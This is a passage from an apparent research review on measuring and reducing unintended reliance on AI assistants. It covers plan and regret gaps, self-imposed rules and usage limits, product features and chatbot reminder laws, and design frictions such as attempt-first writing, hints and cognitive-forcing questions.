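A simpler method is to ask people about each task before and after they do it. The woman with 20 tasks planned to use AI on 6 and used it on 12, so her plan gap is 6. Her plans for individual tasks tell more:

| | Used AI | Worked alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to use AI | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Planned to work alone | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

She used AI on 7 tasks that she had meant to do alone, and did one task alone that she had meant to give to AI. She departed from her plan on 8 of the 20 tasks, but the plan gap is only 6 because it subtracts the one from the 7. The gap would still be 6 if she had also worked alone on the other 5 tasks planned for AI and used AI on 5 more that she had meant to do alone. She would still have used AI on 12 tasks, but would have departed from her plan on 18.

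Afterwards, she says which uses she regrets. If she regrets only 3 of the 7 unplanned uses, she would have wanted 9 uses in total, so her preference gap is 3. The other 4 look like reasonable changes of mind. Researchers should also ask about the tasks she did alone. If she wishes she had used AI on one of them, she would have wanted 10 uses and the gap falls to 2, although she still regrets 3 uses.

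To measure the forecast gap, a person could estimate the chance that she will use AI on each task, which avoids the rounding problem in yes-or-no predictions. Suppose she says 75% for each of the 6 tasks she plans to use AI on and 25% for each of the other 14. Her forecast is 4.5 + 3.5 = 8 uses. If she then uses AI on 5 of the 6 tasks and 7 of the 14, she has used it 12 times, 4 more than she forecast. Tasks she had meant to do alone account for 3.5 of those 4.

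One week of data from one person is too little to describe her habits. She used AI on 7 of the 14 tasks she meant to do alone, but if each was an independent choice, her usual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%. Tasks also differ in size, so researchers should record roughly how long each would take. Since a person can ask for a hint or for the whole answer, she should record in her plan how much help she means to get.

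### What can distort the results

Writing down a plan can make people stick to it, so some days should have no questions. If a participant sends 10 requests on days with questions and 13 on days without, the questions probably reduce her use. Rewards for accurate predictions could also tempt people to change their behaviour to match them, but in the phone experiment, people offered $5 used their phones no differently from people offered $1.

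Because people misremember how much they use AI, researchers should measure use from logs or donated chat histories and ask people only about their intentions and regrets. They should ask about regret soon after the task and again a few weeks later, when the relief of finishing has faded and people may have learned whether they missed anything.

Stigma can make people regret AI uses that did them no harm, or hide harmful ones. Neutral wording helps, as does asking about a particular task instead of AI use in general. Researchers could also ask participants whether they would still rather have worked without AI if nobody could find out they had used it. If the regret disappears, it was probably about other people's opinions.

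A new model released during a study can change both plans and behaviour. If researchers randomly assign people to groups and run the groups at the same time, the release affects every group, so comparisons between them remain fair. The plan gap may still jump for a week or two until people adjust their plans. Researchers should record the date of each release and analyse the weeks around it separately. If they use a language model to label the logs, they should label all the logs with the same version after the study ends.

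### A study that researchers could run

A workable study could spend eight weeks following 600 students and office workers who already use AI several times a week. Zhao and colleagues recruited about as many people. Each morning, participants would list about four tasks and say how much help they planned to get from AI on each and how likely they were to use it. A browser extension would log their use of the main assistants. In the evening, they would match their tasks to the log, note anything that had changed, and say what they would choose if they could do each task again. On one random day a week, they would get no questions.

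For the first two weeks, participants would work as usual and name the kinds of task they most wanted to do without AI. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to three groups for four weeks. One group could lock AI for those kinds of task in advance and would have to wait to unlock it. Another would earn a small payment for doing them without AI. The third would carry on as before. Because participants would name the tasks before hearing about the payments, they could not pick easy ones to earn more. The payments and locks would end for the last two weeks, when the researchers would use the logs to check whether any change lasted.

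The main outcome would be the share of tasks that people planned to do without AI but then used it for. Suppose this share varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 6 points between groups. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (20/6)² ≈ 178 people, so recruiting 200 per group would allow for about one in nine dropping out.

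Participants would also take a short test without AI at the beginning and end, on the kind of work they had said they wanted to do alone. Someone whose plan gap shrinks because she keeps to her plans should do at least as well on the second test. If the gap shrinks because she now needs AI help and plans to use it, her score should fall.

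## Personal rules, usage limits and disclosure

A person can keep to her plan for using AI by locking her access to it in advance, without changing the assistant's answers. She can also write rules for herself, set reminders, or look at a report of what she uses AI for. A lock requires self-control only when she sets it, while a written rule requires it every time she gets stuck.

### Rules that students wrote for themselves

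Padiyath and colleagues tried written rules with the 217 students in their Python course, using a non-binding document they called a GenAI contract. The idea came from harm reduction, a public health approach that tries to make risky behaviour safer instead of forbidding it. The course already allowed students to use AI if they declared it. Students could earn up to 1.5% of their final grade for the contract, regardless of what they wrote in it.

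In the second week, students wrote down what they wanted from the course and at least one rule. The template suggested saying how they would or would not use AI, in what situation, and why. They reviewed their rules in the fifth and eleventh weeks, each time just after a supervised exam had shown them what they could do without AI.

| What students reported in the final review | Students | Share of 185 |
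|---|---|---|
| The contract changed how they thought about AI | 108 | 58% |
| They already had a settled approach | 46 | 25% |
| They forgot the contract between reviews | 23 | 13% |
| They valued their rules but dropped them under pressure | 21 | 11% |

A student could appear in more than one row.

The 58% doesn't show that anyone used AI less. Students were asked whether the contract had changed their use of AI or their thinking about it, so they could say yes without having changed what they did. Another 32 students did not complete the final review, and if the contract changed nothing for them, the share falls to 50%. The researchers were also instructors, and they sorted the answers without a formal coding scheme.

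All the students had a contract, so there was no comparison group, and nobody logged how much they used AI. Taking two exams without AI might have made them think harder about their AI use even without a contract. The final review also asked whether they had used AI more or less since the first exam, but Padiyath and colleagues give no figures for the answers. A better trial would give the contract to a random half of the class and compare logged AI use between the two halves.

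Some students forgot their rules because they had to open the document only three times during the term. They suggested weekly check-ins, examples from earlier students and a screen-time limit for AI. Padiyath and colleagues want to put the rules where students decide whether to use AI, and to space out assignments so that fewer students start too late. Spacing out assignments would probably help the 21 students who dropped their rules under pressure more than moving the rules would, because they hadn't forgotten them.

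### Why if-then plans suit new behaviour

In psychology, an implementation intention is a rule that ties a response to a situation, such as "If I have been stuck on an error for 30 minutes, then I will ask AI to explain the concept." A student with such a rule has decided in advance when to ask for help, while one who has only resolved to use AI less must decide what that means every time she gets stuck.

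The plan works if getting stuck brings the planned response to mind. If a student has no routine yet, little competes with that response. But if she has opened ChatGPT at every error message for a year, each new one prompts her to open it again, and she may be typing before she remembers the plan. Padiyath and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Gollwitzer and Sheeran for the conclusion that if-then plans are better at starting new behaviours than at changing strong habits.

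The course's results are consistent with this conclusion but don't test it well. Many students who found the contract useful had arrived without an approach to AI, while those with an established approach reported no change. But some of those who reported no change were content with how they used AI, so they had no reason to change. Researchers would need students who want to break a habit to test whether if-then plans work against one.

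Cutting down on AI also requires following through repeatedly, whereas booking a cancer screening requires it only once. Padiyath and colleagues estimate that a programming student faces hundreds of decisions about AI. If she keeps her rule 99% of the time and faces 300 decisions in a term, she can expect to break it about three times, and her chance of never breaking it is only 5%. Three lapses do little harm unless she takes the first as proof that the rule has failed.

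The wording of a rule probably matters too. One student planned to use AI when office hours weren't available, which they never are at midnight before a deadline. "If I'm stuck, I won't open ChatGPT" is stricter but doesn't help her solve the problem. She would do better with a rule that gives her something else to do, such as printing the value of each variable and then asking a classmate.

Good study habits may not be enough either. Padiyath and colleagues cite work by Margulieux and co-authors that found no relationship between students' strategies for managing their own learning and their use of AI. They also describe a controlled study by Wang and co-authors that combined ChatGPT with steps for planning and reflection. Students' motivation improved but their learning did not, and when the steps came with little support, students skipped them to finish sooner.

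### Soft and hard limits

Limits have worked better than rules, at least on phones. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, giving people the option to set limits reduced their social media use by about 22 minutes a day. The main difficulty is choosing how strict to make them. A soft limit, like the one in Apple's Screen Time, only warns the user, who can dismiss it by tapping "Ignore Limit". A hard limit, like the one in the desktop program Freedom, locks the user out until the time is up.

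Hard limits reduce use more, but *SwitchTube* notes that they often frustrate people into abandoning the tool. Some researchers have tried levels of strictness in between. LocknType makes people type a string of digits before they can open a distracting app. GoalKeeper locks them out of their phones for longer each time they exceed their goal.

People also weaken their own settings. Users of HabitLab, a program that offered easier and harder obstacles to distraction, tended to start with the hard ones and drift to the easy ones, while still hoping to return to the hard ones later. Some had probably found that the hard obstacles interfered with useful activities, but others may have given in to temptation by choosing an easier setting.

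Delaying any loosening of a limit until the next day would help to tell these cases apart. Someone who has found the limit impractical will still want to loosen it, but someone who is tempted right now gains nothing by doing so. When she thinks about tomorrow, she weighs the effort and the loss of skill equally. In the earlier example, she would compare 6 with 8.4 and leave the limit in place.

Limits also block things people need. One participant in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had to switch off a blocking program to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted more time. This problem is worse with AI, because the same chatbot that checks a reference can also write the whole essay.

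SwitchTube, a prototype app for watching YouTube, gave people finer control by letting them switch between a mode that opened with a search box and one that opened with recommended videos. In a study, 46 Americans used each mode on its own for a week and the switchable version for another week. They felt more in control and more satisfied with the switchable version, and thought it fitted their goals better. All of them had wanted to change how they used YouTube, and a week is too short to show whether they would have drifted towards the more tempting recommendations.

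The same researchers surveyed 606 YouTube users about what they wanted to change. About a third of the users' goals were to watch less, but about half were to watch different things. If AI users are similar, many of them want a different kind of help rather than less, and a limit on total use would suit them badly. A lock on particular kinds of task would suit them better, but the software would have to recognise those tasks.

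### Do people ask for too much restriction?

In the experiment on internet surfing described earlier, Ek and Samahita found that people demanded more commitment than they needed. Their online experiment, reported in *Too much commitment?* (2023), had a different overall result. They gave people a tedious task next to tempting YouTube videos and let them pay to have the videos removed. Paying worked only some of the time, so even people who were keen to pay sometimes faced the videos, and the researchers could measure how much those people lost by being tempted.

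Someone who would pay $3 to remove the videos but loses only $1 when she faces them is asking for too much commitment. A significant share of participants made this mistake because they were too pessimistic about how they would cope. Even more participants asked for too little commitment, for example by being willing to pay only $1 to avoid losing $3, and their total losses were larger.

If the same holds for AI, offering a limit won't help many of the people who would benefit from one. Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require social media platforms to regularly prompt users to consider a limit, or to start them with a default limit they can change or turn off. A default is harder to choose for AI, because an hour a day may be far too much for a student who wants to write her own essays and far too little for a programmer who works with an assistant all day. If most people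 have to override the default, they will learn to click past it.

### Limits in today's products

Claude users can set a reminder to appear after they have used it for a chosen amount of time in a day. They can also set quiet hours. If they open Claude during those hours, a message reminds them that they had set the time aside for something else. Both features are in beta and, according to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, "Neither is a hard lock".

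ChatGPT's hard limit on use is for teenagers, and their parents set it. Parents who link their account to their child's can schedule quiet hours when the child can't use ChatGPT at all, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) introduces study hours, which teenagers can set for themselves. During study hours, new conversations start in a mode that guides students through a problem step by step.

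| | Who sets it | What it does | How to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude break reminder | The user | Shows a reminder after a chosen amount of daily time | Snooze or dismiss it |
| Claude quiet hours | The user | Shows a reminder when the user opens Claude | Choose "Continue" |
| ChatGPT quiet hours | A parent | Blocks the teenager's access | Unlink the accounts, which notifies the parent |
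| ChatGPT study hours | The teenager or a parent | Starts new conversations in study mode | Use a project or a customised GPT, where it doesn't apply |

ChatGPT's quiet hours are off by default, and they are not a commitment device because the teenager they restrict does not choose them. An adult who wants to lock herself out of Claude needs outside software, such as Freedom. She would also have to block the other assistants, as Zhao and colleagues did for their two-week break, because she could easily switch to one of them.

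Claude's break reminder is based on time spent using Claude, so someone who has Claude write three reports in ten minutes may never see the reminder. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives figures on whether these settings change how much people use AI.

### Telling people about their own use

Companies and researchers can also try disclosure, which means telling people facts about their use of AI and leaving the decision to them. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a page that summarises a user's topics, habits and types of task over periods from one month to a year. Anthropic promised in *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) that the page would soon show time spent as well. The page also includes questions for users, such as what they would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster.

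According to Anthropic, Claude prepares the monthly recap only when a user opens the page and has Claude's memory feature on. The recap therefore mostly reaches people who are already curious about their use, since those who have lost track of it are less likely to look.

It is unclear whether such reports change behaviour. In the study of donated chat histories, 19 of 52 people who had seen a report intended to ask AI for fewer judgements, but nobody checked whether they did. The evidence from phones is discouraging, since the people studied by Allcott and colleagues accurately predicted how much they would use social media and still used it more than they wanted.

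A usage report might be more useful if it compared a person's use with their plan. For example, if a student tells Claude that she wants to keep writing her own introductions, the report could show her a month later how many she asked it to write. She could then see the gap between her plan and her use, which a list of her favourite topics would not show.

### Correcting beliefs about time saved

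Yu and colleagues propose correcting people's false beliefs about how much time AI saves. They argue that people who don't know they are wrong have no reason to change. Participants who used AI and those who worked alone both often said they did so because it was faster, so accurate timings would at least address that reason. The researchers haven't tested this.

They infer from their third experiment that experience by itself isn't enough, because people who first worked alone did not go on to use AI any less. But those participants had nothing to compare their experience with. Someone who adds 27 and 56 in her head doesn't find out how long it would have taken with a chatbot. A fair test would show her how long the task takes each way.

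Feedback helped in Ngai and Gilbert's reminder experiment, but it was personal and came straight after each round. An average of other people's results would probably persuade fewer users, since anyone can believe they are faster than average.

Such figures also go out of date. AI slowed METR's developers down in early 2025 but was probably saving them time within a year, so a warning based on the first result would soon have discouraged programmers from using a tool that helped them. An assistant could avoid this by timing the user's own recent tasks.

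### Warnings about lost skill

A warning can change a person's choice only if it changes what she believes. The person in the earlier example hands over a task because it saves her 10 units of effort, while she counts the 14 units of skill she will lose as only 0.6 × 14, or 8.4. If she already knows about the 14 units, a reminder won't change her choice. The warning would have to convince her that she will lose more than about 16.7 units, because 0.6 × 16.7 is about 10.

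Many people already seem to know about the risk, including the chess players who pressed their help button more and more, and the American students whose worry about AI grew along with their use of it. Warnings might still help, because both groups might have used AI even more if they had been less worried. Testing this would require a trial that warns some users and not others.

An unaided test is probably a better warning than a general statement, because a student who fails the kind of exercise she has given ChatGPT all term learns something about her ability.

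### False belief or temptation?

The chess players seem to show that people rely on AI knowingly, while Yu and colleagues think that people rely on it because they are mistaken. Both accounts could be right in their own settings, because the experiments differ. The chess button did reveal the best move, so players had no false belief about its immediate benefit to correct. On Yu and colleagues' easy tasks, AI saved no time, and participants had no skill they cared about losing.

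A false belief and a self-control problem can also combine. Suppose handing over a task saves the same person only 7 units of effort, but she believes it saves 12.

| | She believes AI saves 12 | She knows AI saves 7 |
|---|---|---|
| She counts the lost skill at 0.6 of its value | 12 is more than 8.4, so she hands it over | 7 is less than 8.4, so she does it herself |
| She counts the lost skill in full | 12 is less than 14, so she does it herself | 7 is less than 14, so she does it herself |

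She hands over the task only if she has both problems, so either an accurate figure for the savings or a lock would be enough to stop her. But if AI really saves her 10 units, an accurate figure won't stop her, because 10 is still more than 8.4. As assistants get better, this will be true of more tasks, so telling people the true savings will do less to keep them to their plans, and limits should matter more.

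### Break reminders

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence* quotes one that read, "is this a good time for a break?" The company said it would keep adjusting when and how they appeared. A year later it included break reminders in ChatGPT for Teens.

OpenAI also said that it measures success by whether people come back, not by how long they stay, according to 9to5Mac (2025). A break reminder fits that goal because someone who takes a break and returns in an hour counts as a success. The reminder is less suited to people who call themselves dependent on chatbots, because Milton and colleagues found that they open chatbots more often but don't stay longer.

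Reminders may work better when they refer to what the person meant to do. Choi and colleagues point out that people tend to ignore routine pop-ups unrelated to what they are doing. Their program first asks what the user intends to do, with up to two follow-up questions to make the answer more precise. A language model then checks the screen every two seconds, and the program sends a polite notification if the user has strayed.

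Over three weeks, 22 people tried this program, a simple reminder of their intention, and a program that only recorded their activity. They were off task 10.4% of the time with the new program and 16.6% with the simple reminder. Their own ratings of how well they kept to their intentions rose only slightly, from 4.23 to 4.44. A language model estimated the time off task, so the measured improvement depends partly on how well the model can judge distraction.

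This method would need changes to catch unintended reliance on AI. The researchers tested the model by pairing recordings of one task with the stated intention for another, and it was correct 88% of the time. But a woman who means to write an essay herself and then has ChatGPT write it stays on topic throughout, so the program would need a record of which parts she wanted to do herself. Some participants also found the notifications a burden, and people behind on a deadline may find them easiest to ignore.

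### Laws on companion chatbots

Several American states now require chatbot reminders, mainly to protect people who form relationships with chatbots. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. If operators of companion chatbots know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. The law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

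New York's law covers users of all ages and has been in force since 5 November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) doesn't mention a break, but the governor's announcement, carried by Flack Broadcasting, presented the notices as a way to "Interrupt extended use". The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but according to Mondaq, users can't sue.

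The laws don't clearly cover ordinary assistants. California's law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, except those used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. New York's law excludes systems used primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. A general chatbot that people use for both homework and companionship therefore seems more likely to be covered in California than in New York, while a coding assistant is probably covered in neither.

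Other states have different rules for how often users must be reminded that they are talking to AI, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*.

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No regular reminder | Every three hours |

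The laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027.

These notices may help someone who has begun to treat a chatbot as a friend. They are of little use to someone who relies on AI for reports and spreadsheets more than she intended, because she already knows it isn't human.

California has since gone beyond reminders. On 10 September 2026, the governor signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. The law, known as Adam's Law after a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, will impose time limits on minors' use of chatbots and require operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

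*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Some adults could therefore face time limits too. Researchers could then compare how much people use the same chatbot in California and in states without such a law, before and after the limits begin.

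## Changing how and when the assistant helps

Besides limiting how long a person uses an assistant, designers can change what happens when she asks for help. The assistant can require her to try first, question her before she accepts an answer, or give a hint instead of a solution. It can also control when help appears, so that she doesn't have to ask. Researchers call a deliberate delay or extra step "friction."

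### How an extra step changes a decision

In the earlier example, a person who hands over a task saves 10 units of effort and loses 14 units of skill, which she counts as only 8.4 when she decides. Suppose the assistant won't help until she has made an attempt that takes 3 units of effort. If she would still lose the full 14 units of skill by handing over the rest, she finishes the task herself, because the 7 units of effort she could still save are less than 8.4. A token attempt that takes 1 unit would leave 9 units to save, so she would still hand the task over.

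The same requirement is a nuisance to someone who is right to delegate. If the skill is worth only 2 units, she will spend 3 units of effort on the attempt, gain very little from it and then hand over the rest. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* describes earlier work on this trade-off, in which too little friction left users skimming and too much burdened them.

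Some friction has no benefit. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) aimed to direct users' effort towards the task and their own reasoning. It tried capitalising letters at random, making replies shake and replacing nouns with symbols, but dropped all three because the replies became too hard to read. However, Ibrahim and colleagues note that a frictionless interface can give people the impression that they needn't check the output.

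### Help that the system times

People often ask for help at the wrong moment or not at all. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, had 32 people answer factual questions while sensors recorded their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin. Software used these signals to predict when each person was struggling, and a language model then offered a clarification or explanation. Accuracy rose from 41% to 62%. Participants also rated this help as more efficient and dependable than help offered at random or at the wrong times.

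The researchers wanted better survey answers, so they had no reason to test what people could do alone afterwards. The design mainly helps people who ask for too little help. In earlier surveys, often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional explanations. For someone who asks for too much, the system would instead have to detect when she could manage alone and withhold help, which would probably annoy her more.

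An assistant that chooses when to help can simply alert users to an important decision and leave them to make it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. In some games the AI alerted players to critical moments, in some it showed them the best move at those moments, and in others it gave no help. Showing the best move improved the immediate decision more than an alert did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Alerts improved both the immediate decision and later moves.

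One player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the revealed moves without calculating. Others may have struggled because a move they would never have found can lead to a position they don't understand. The same could happen to a programmer who accepts a clever piece of code and then has to extend it.

Alerts gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of revealed moves, but helped novices less. They also require a system that can identify which moments matter. A chess engine can do this for a game, but there is no equivalent for an essay. The 12-week chess training can't show how much alerts help, because Poulidis gave them to both groups.

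### Requiring an attempt first

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested an attempt-first rule on 398 people who wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. Some wrote without AI and some had an ordinary chatbot. In the attempt-first group, the chatbot only coached people until their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. They could then switch to a mode that wrote text for them. A timer group had the same two modes, but their writing mode unlocked after a delay copied from someone in the attempt-first group, regardless of what their own draft contained. Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages on the same subject, without AI help.

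| Average per person | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Attempt first | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of essay matching the AI's text word for word | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Messages to the AI | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent checking passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

The attempt-first group copied much less than people with an ordinary chatbot, although they sent more than twice as many messages. They spent almost five minutes longer writing and reported more effort (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but were not significantly more frustrated or less satisfied. They then checked the passages faster and about as accurately, so their total time was the same.

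Su and colleagues suggest that working with the evidence early made the second task quicker. This explanation is incomplete at best, because people who had no AI also had to work with the evidence, and they spent 21 minutes on the passages.

It is also unclear whether the attempt itself reduced copying, since the timer group copied as little as the attempt-first group. The timer unlocked the writing mode for 60 people, 38 of whom had not yet met the attempt-first conditions, including 16 who had written nothing. Coaching or delay alone may therefore be enough to reduce copying. But 34 of the 94 people in the timer group never got the writing mode, some because of a software fault, compared with 9 of 107 in the attempt-first group. This lack of access would itself have reduced copying in the timer group. The researchers also recruited the timer group later, so they did not assign people to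 it at random.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, tested whether people could write well alone after using AI. One group had to submit a position and an outline before the AI panel opened, then compare the AI's points with their own and write the final text themselves. A second group had instructions to adopt the AI's text with minimal changes, and a third worked without AI. Between 15 and 20 minutes later, everyone wrote another essay alone, and raters who did not know which group each writer was in scored its reasoning from 1 to 7.

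In the main analysis of 659 people, those who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than those who had worked without AI. The outline-first group scored 0.59 points higher than the group that adopted the text, and no lower than the group without AI. The outline-first group had spent only about a minute longer on their first essay.

The outline may not account for all of the gain, because this group also compared, judged and rewrote. Ordinary users would probably gain less from the routine, since the comparison group was told to rely on AI about as heavily as possible.

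Making people wait for an assistant can also reduce how much it helps them. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test that paid for correct answers. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some got it after 10 minutes and some had only the text. Everyone took the test without the text or the tutor. Students with constant access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, which could be due to chance.

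The difference between the two tutor groups (0.21) is only weak evidence that waiting did harm, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. It does not support the researchers' prediction that waiting would help. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long prompts as soon as the tutor became available, while those with constant access began gradually.

Friction may have seemed more effective in the writing experiments because of the type of task. The economics tutor could explain the text but could not do the students' learning for them. A chatbot can write an entire essay, so delaying access to it protects more of the writer's own work. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of students learning mathematical proofs, earlier access to AI help raised homework scores but produced no detectable advantage on the next exam, which students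 took without AI.

None of the experiments by Su, Liu, Fischer and their colleagues gave participants an ordinary chatbot afterwards to see whether they now relied on it less. Unaided tests don't show how much people will choose to do themselves when they can use a chatbot freely, because they only measure what people can do without one.

### Questions before accepting an answer

Other designs let the AI do the work but make the user think before accepting it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before seeing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another had to work out how the result would change if a step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

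The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to people's mental load. Asking both kinds of question seemed to bring no further benefit and may have been worse. But users thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two designs by polling users would have picked the less effective one.

These questions can help people catch an AI's mistakes, but they come too late to prevent much unintended reliance. If a man wanted to write his wedding speech himself, the program has already drafted it for him by the time it asks about the draft's assumptions. To help him, the program would have to start by asking which parts he wants to do himself.

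### Hints in place of answers

A hint can protect learning if it leaves the student something useful to work out, as it largely did in the mathematics experiment by Bastani and co-authors. But *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) points out that researchers had not studied whether such tutors change their help when a student stays stuck. A student in that position may learn less from five hints in a row than from one worked solution.

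Revealing less of the answer is not enough by itself. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, help that revealed the position of one of six objects did not improve people's performance while they had it. Once the help was removed, they placed fewer objects correctly per minute than people who had never had help. This difference was weak for the whole group but clearer among those who had started slower or less accurate. Help that revealed three positions improved performance while it was available and did not harm it on average afterward.

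The likely reason is that the position of one object gives students a small part of the answer but doesn't show them how to solve the next puzzle. A useful hint would show which rule to apply first. Designers should therefore judge a hint by whether it teaches a method, and test it on problems that students solve alone.

Interactive AI tutoring can help students learn when humans supervise it closely. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 students in British secondary schools. Students received either fixed hints or a live tutoring session, led by a human tutor or by LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. Those taught by LearnLM were better at applying what they had learned to new problems than those taught by humans alone. But human tutors reviewed every message LearnLM drafted, which doesn't happen when a student uses an assistant at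 home.

### What makes people ask for a verdict

Personal questions have no worked solution for an assistant to withhold. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues ran further experiments on why people ask AI to judge or decide for them. They had 520 Americans discuss a decision they were unsure about with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human. Both partners were in fact recent AI models, and the one labelled human was told to play a person. People asked for a judgement in 20.0% of their messages to the partner labelled AI and 11.1% of their messages to the one labelled human.

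The instructions changed how the partner behaved as well as what people believed about it, so the researchers looked separately at each person's second message, which followed only one reply from the partner. The gap remained (16.9% against 7.9%), so it didn't depend on a long conversation, but that single reply could have contributed to it. People who described AI in warmer terms beforehand were also more likely to ask it for a judgement.

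Cheng and colleagues then analysed 95,405 messages from an earlier three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a flattering, contrarian or balanced chatbot. Requests for a judgement made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the contrarian one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. Each person sent an average of 94 messages, so the difference is roughly one extra request per person over the three weeks.

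Flattery and contradiction may have had the same effect because both involve taking sides, which could encourage people to ask for more verdicts. If so, training a flattering chatbot to argue wouldn't solve the problem. The gap did not grow over the three weeks, so the experiment provides no evidence that these chatbots created a habit that got stronger with use.

The researchers also tried to make the replies less directive. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", a directive reply tells them whether to do one, while a less directive reply might describe the programmes or help them think through their reasons. Adding a note that the user wanted to work the matter out themselves made models' replies less directive, and a note that the user wanted a fast answer made them more directive. Retraining four open models to prefer less directive replies worked about as well as the first note.

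When the three commercial models had to guess the user's goal, they chose "a fast answer" 47–58% of the time. They may be right about many users but would often be wrong about someone who wants to think for herself and doesn't say so. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether less directive replies led anyone to ask for fewer judgements or make more decisions alone.

### Company aims, ratings and revenue

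Anthropic's standard for Claude is that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This is close to the idea of a preference gap, so it allows someone to rely on Claude for code they don't want to learn to write. The standard is harder to apply when a request doesn't reveal the person's goal, because a student who wants to learn and a shop owner who just needs a working website can make the same request.

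OpenAI and Google offer separate modes for learning. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints, while Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks understanding. When the paper appeared, nobody had systematically evaluated such modes in live classrooms. The coaching chatbot in the experiment by Su and colleagues used Guided Learning, so their results are some evidence that the mode reduces copying, but not that students learn more from it.

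A separate study mode lets a company support learning without changing the chatbot for everyone else. It also leaves the choice to students, who have to turn the mode on just when the ordinary chatbot is most tempting.

User ratings push companies towards direct answers. Cheng and colleagues showed 198 people pairs of replies, one directive and one from a retrained model. People who chose the reply they preferred picked the less directive one 46% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who chose the reply that would better help them develop their own interpretation. The second figure was not clearly different from an even split. An automated scoring model, of the kind developers use in training, also scored the least directive models lower.

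Companies that train on immediate preferences would therefore tend to make their assistants more directive, even if users don't want this in the long run. They could instead ask for ratings a week later, or ask people whether the reply helped them do what they had planned. These ratings would be slower and more expensive to collect, and they would depend on people's memory of their AI use, which is unreliable.

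The financial effect depends on how a company charges. A company that bills for each use earns less when people ask for less. With a flat subscription, a customer who asks for less costs the company less in computing, so moderate use can be profitable as long as she doesn't cancel. But she may well cancel if a rival gives her the answer immediately. OpenAI measures success by whether people come back, so a student who learns enough to stop needing ChatGPT would count as a loss.

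### The paternalism objection

An adult who asks for an answer has usually decided that she wants one, and she could ask for lessons if she wanted them. An assistant that gives her only a hint puts the designer's judgement above hers, although she knows far more about her situation. She may have a sick child and a report due in an hour, or she may be writing in her third language and have no interest in improving her grammar.

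Designers can also be wrong about what will help. Fischer and colleagues expected a 10-minute wait to help students, and it probably didn't. A company that had built the same reasonable idea into a product would probably have made millions of people wait without helping them.

INSEAD Knowledge nevertheless advises organisations that train people with AI to "resist the urge to give users unlimited control". The advice is based on the chess students' growing use of the help button. It is most convincing for training, where people have signed up to learn and a coach would also withhold some answers, and much less so for office workers who just need to finish a report.

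One reply to the objection is that no design is neutral. An assistant that always answers at once also affects what people do, and it favours what they want now over what they planned earlier. That is a good reason to choose the default carefully, but it doesn't justify refusing, because users can change a default but can only respond to a refusal by leaving.

Nor would a single style suit everyone, since the people who donated their chat histories disagreed about how directly AI should answer personal questions.

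### Choosing a mode in advance

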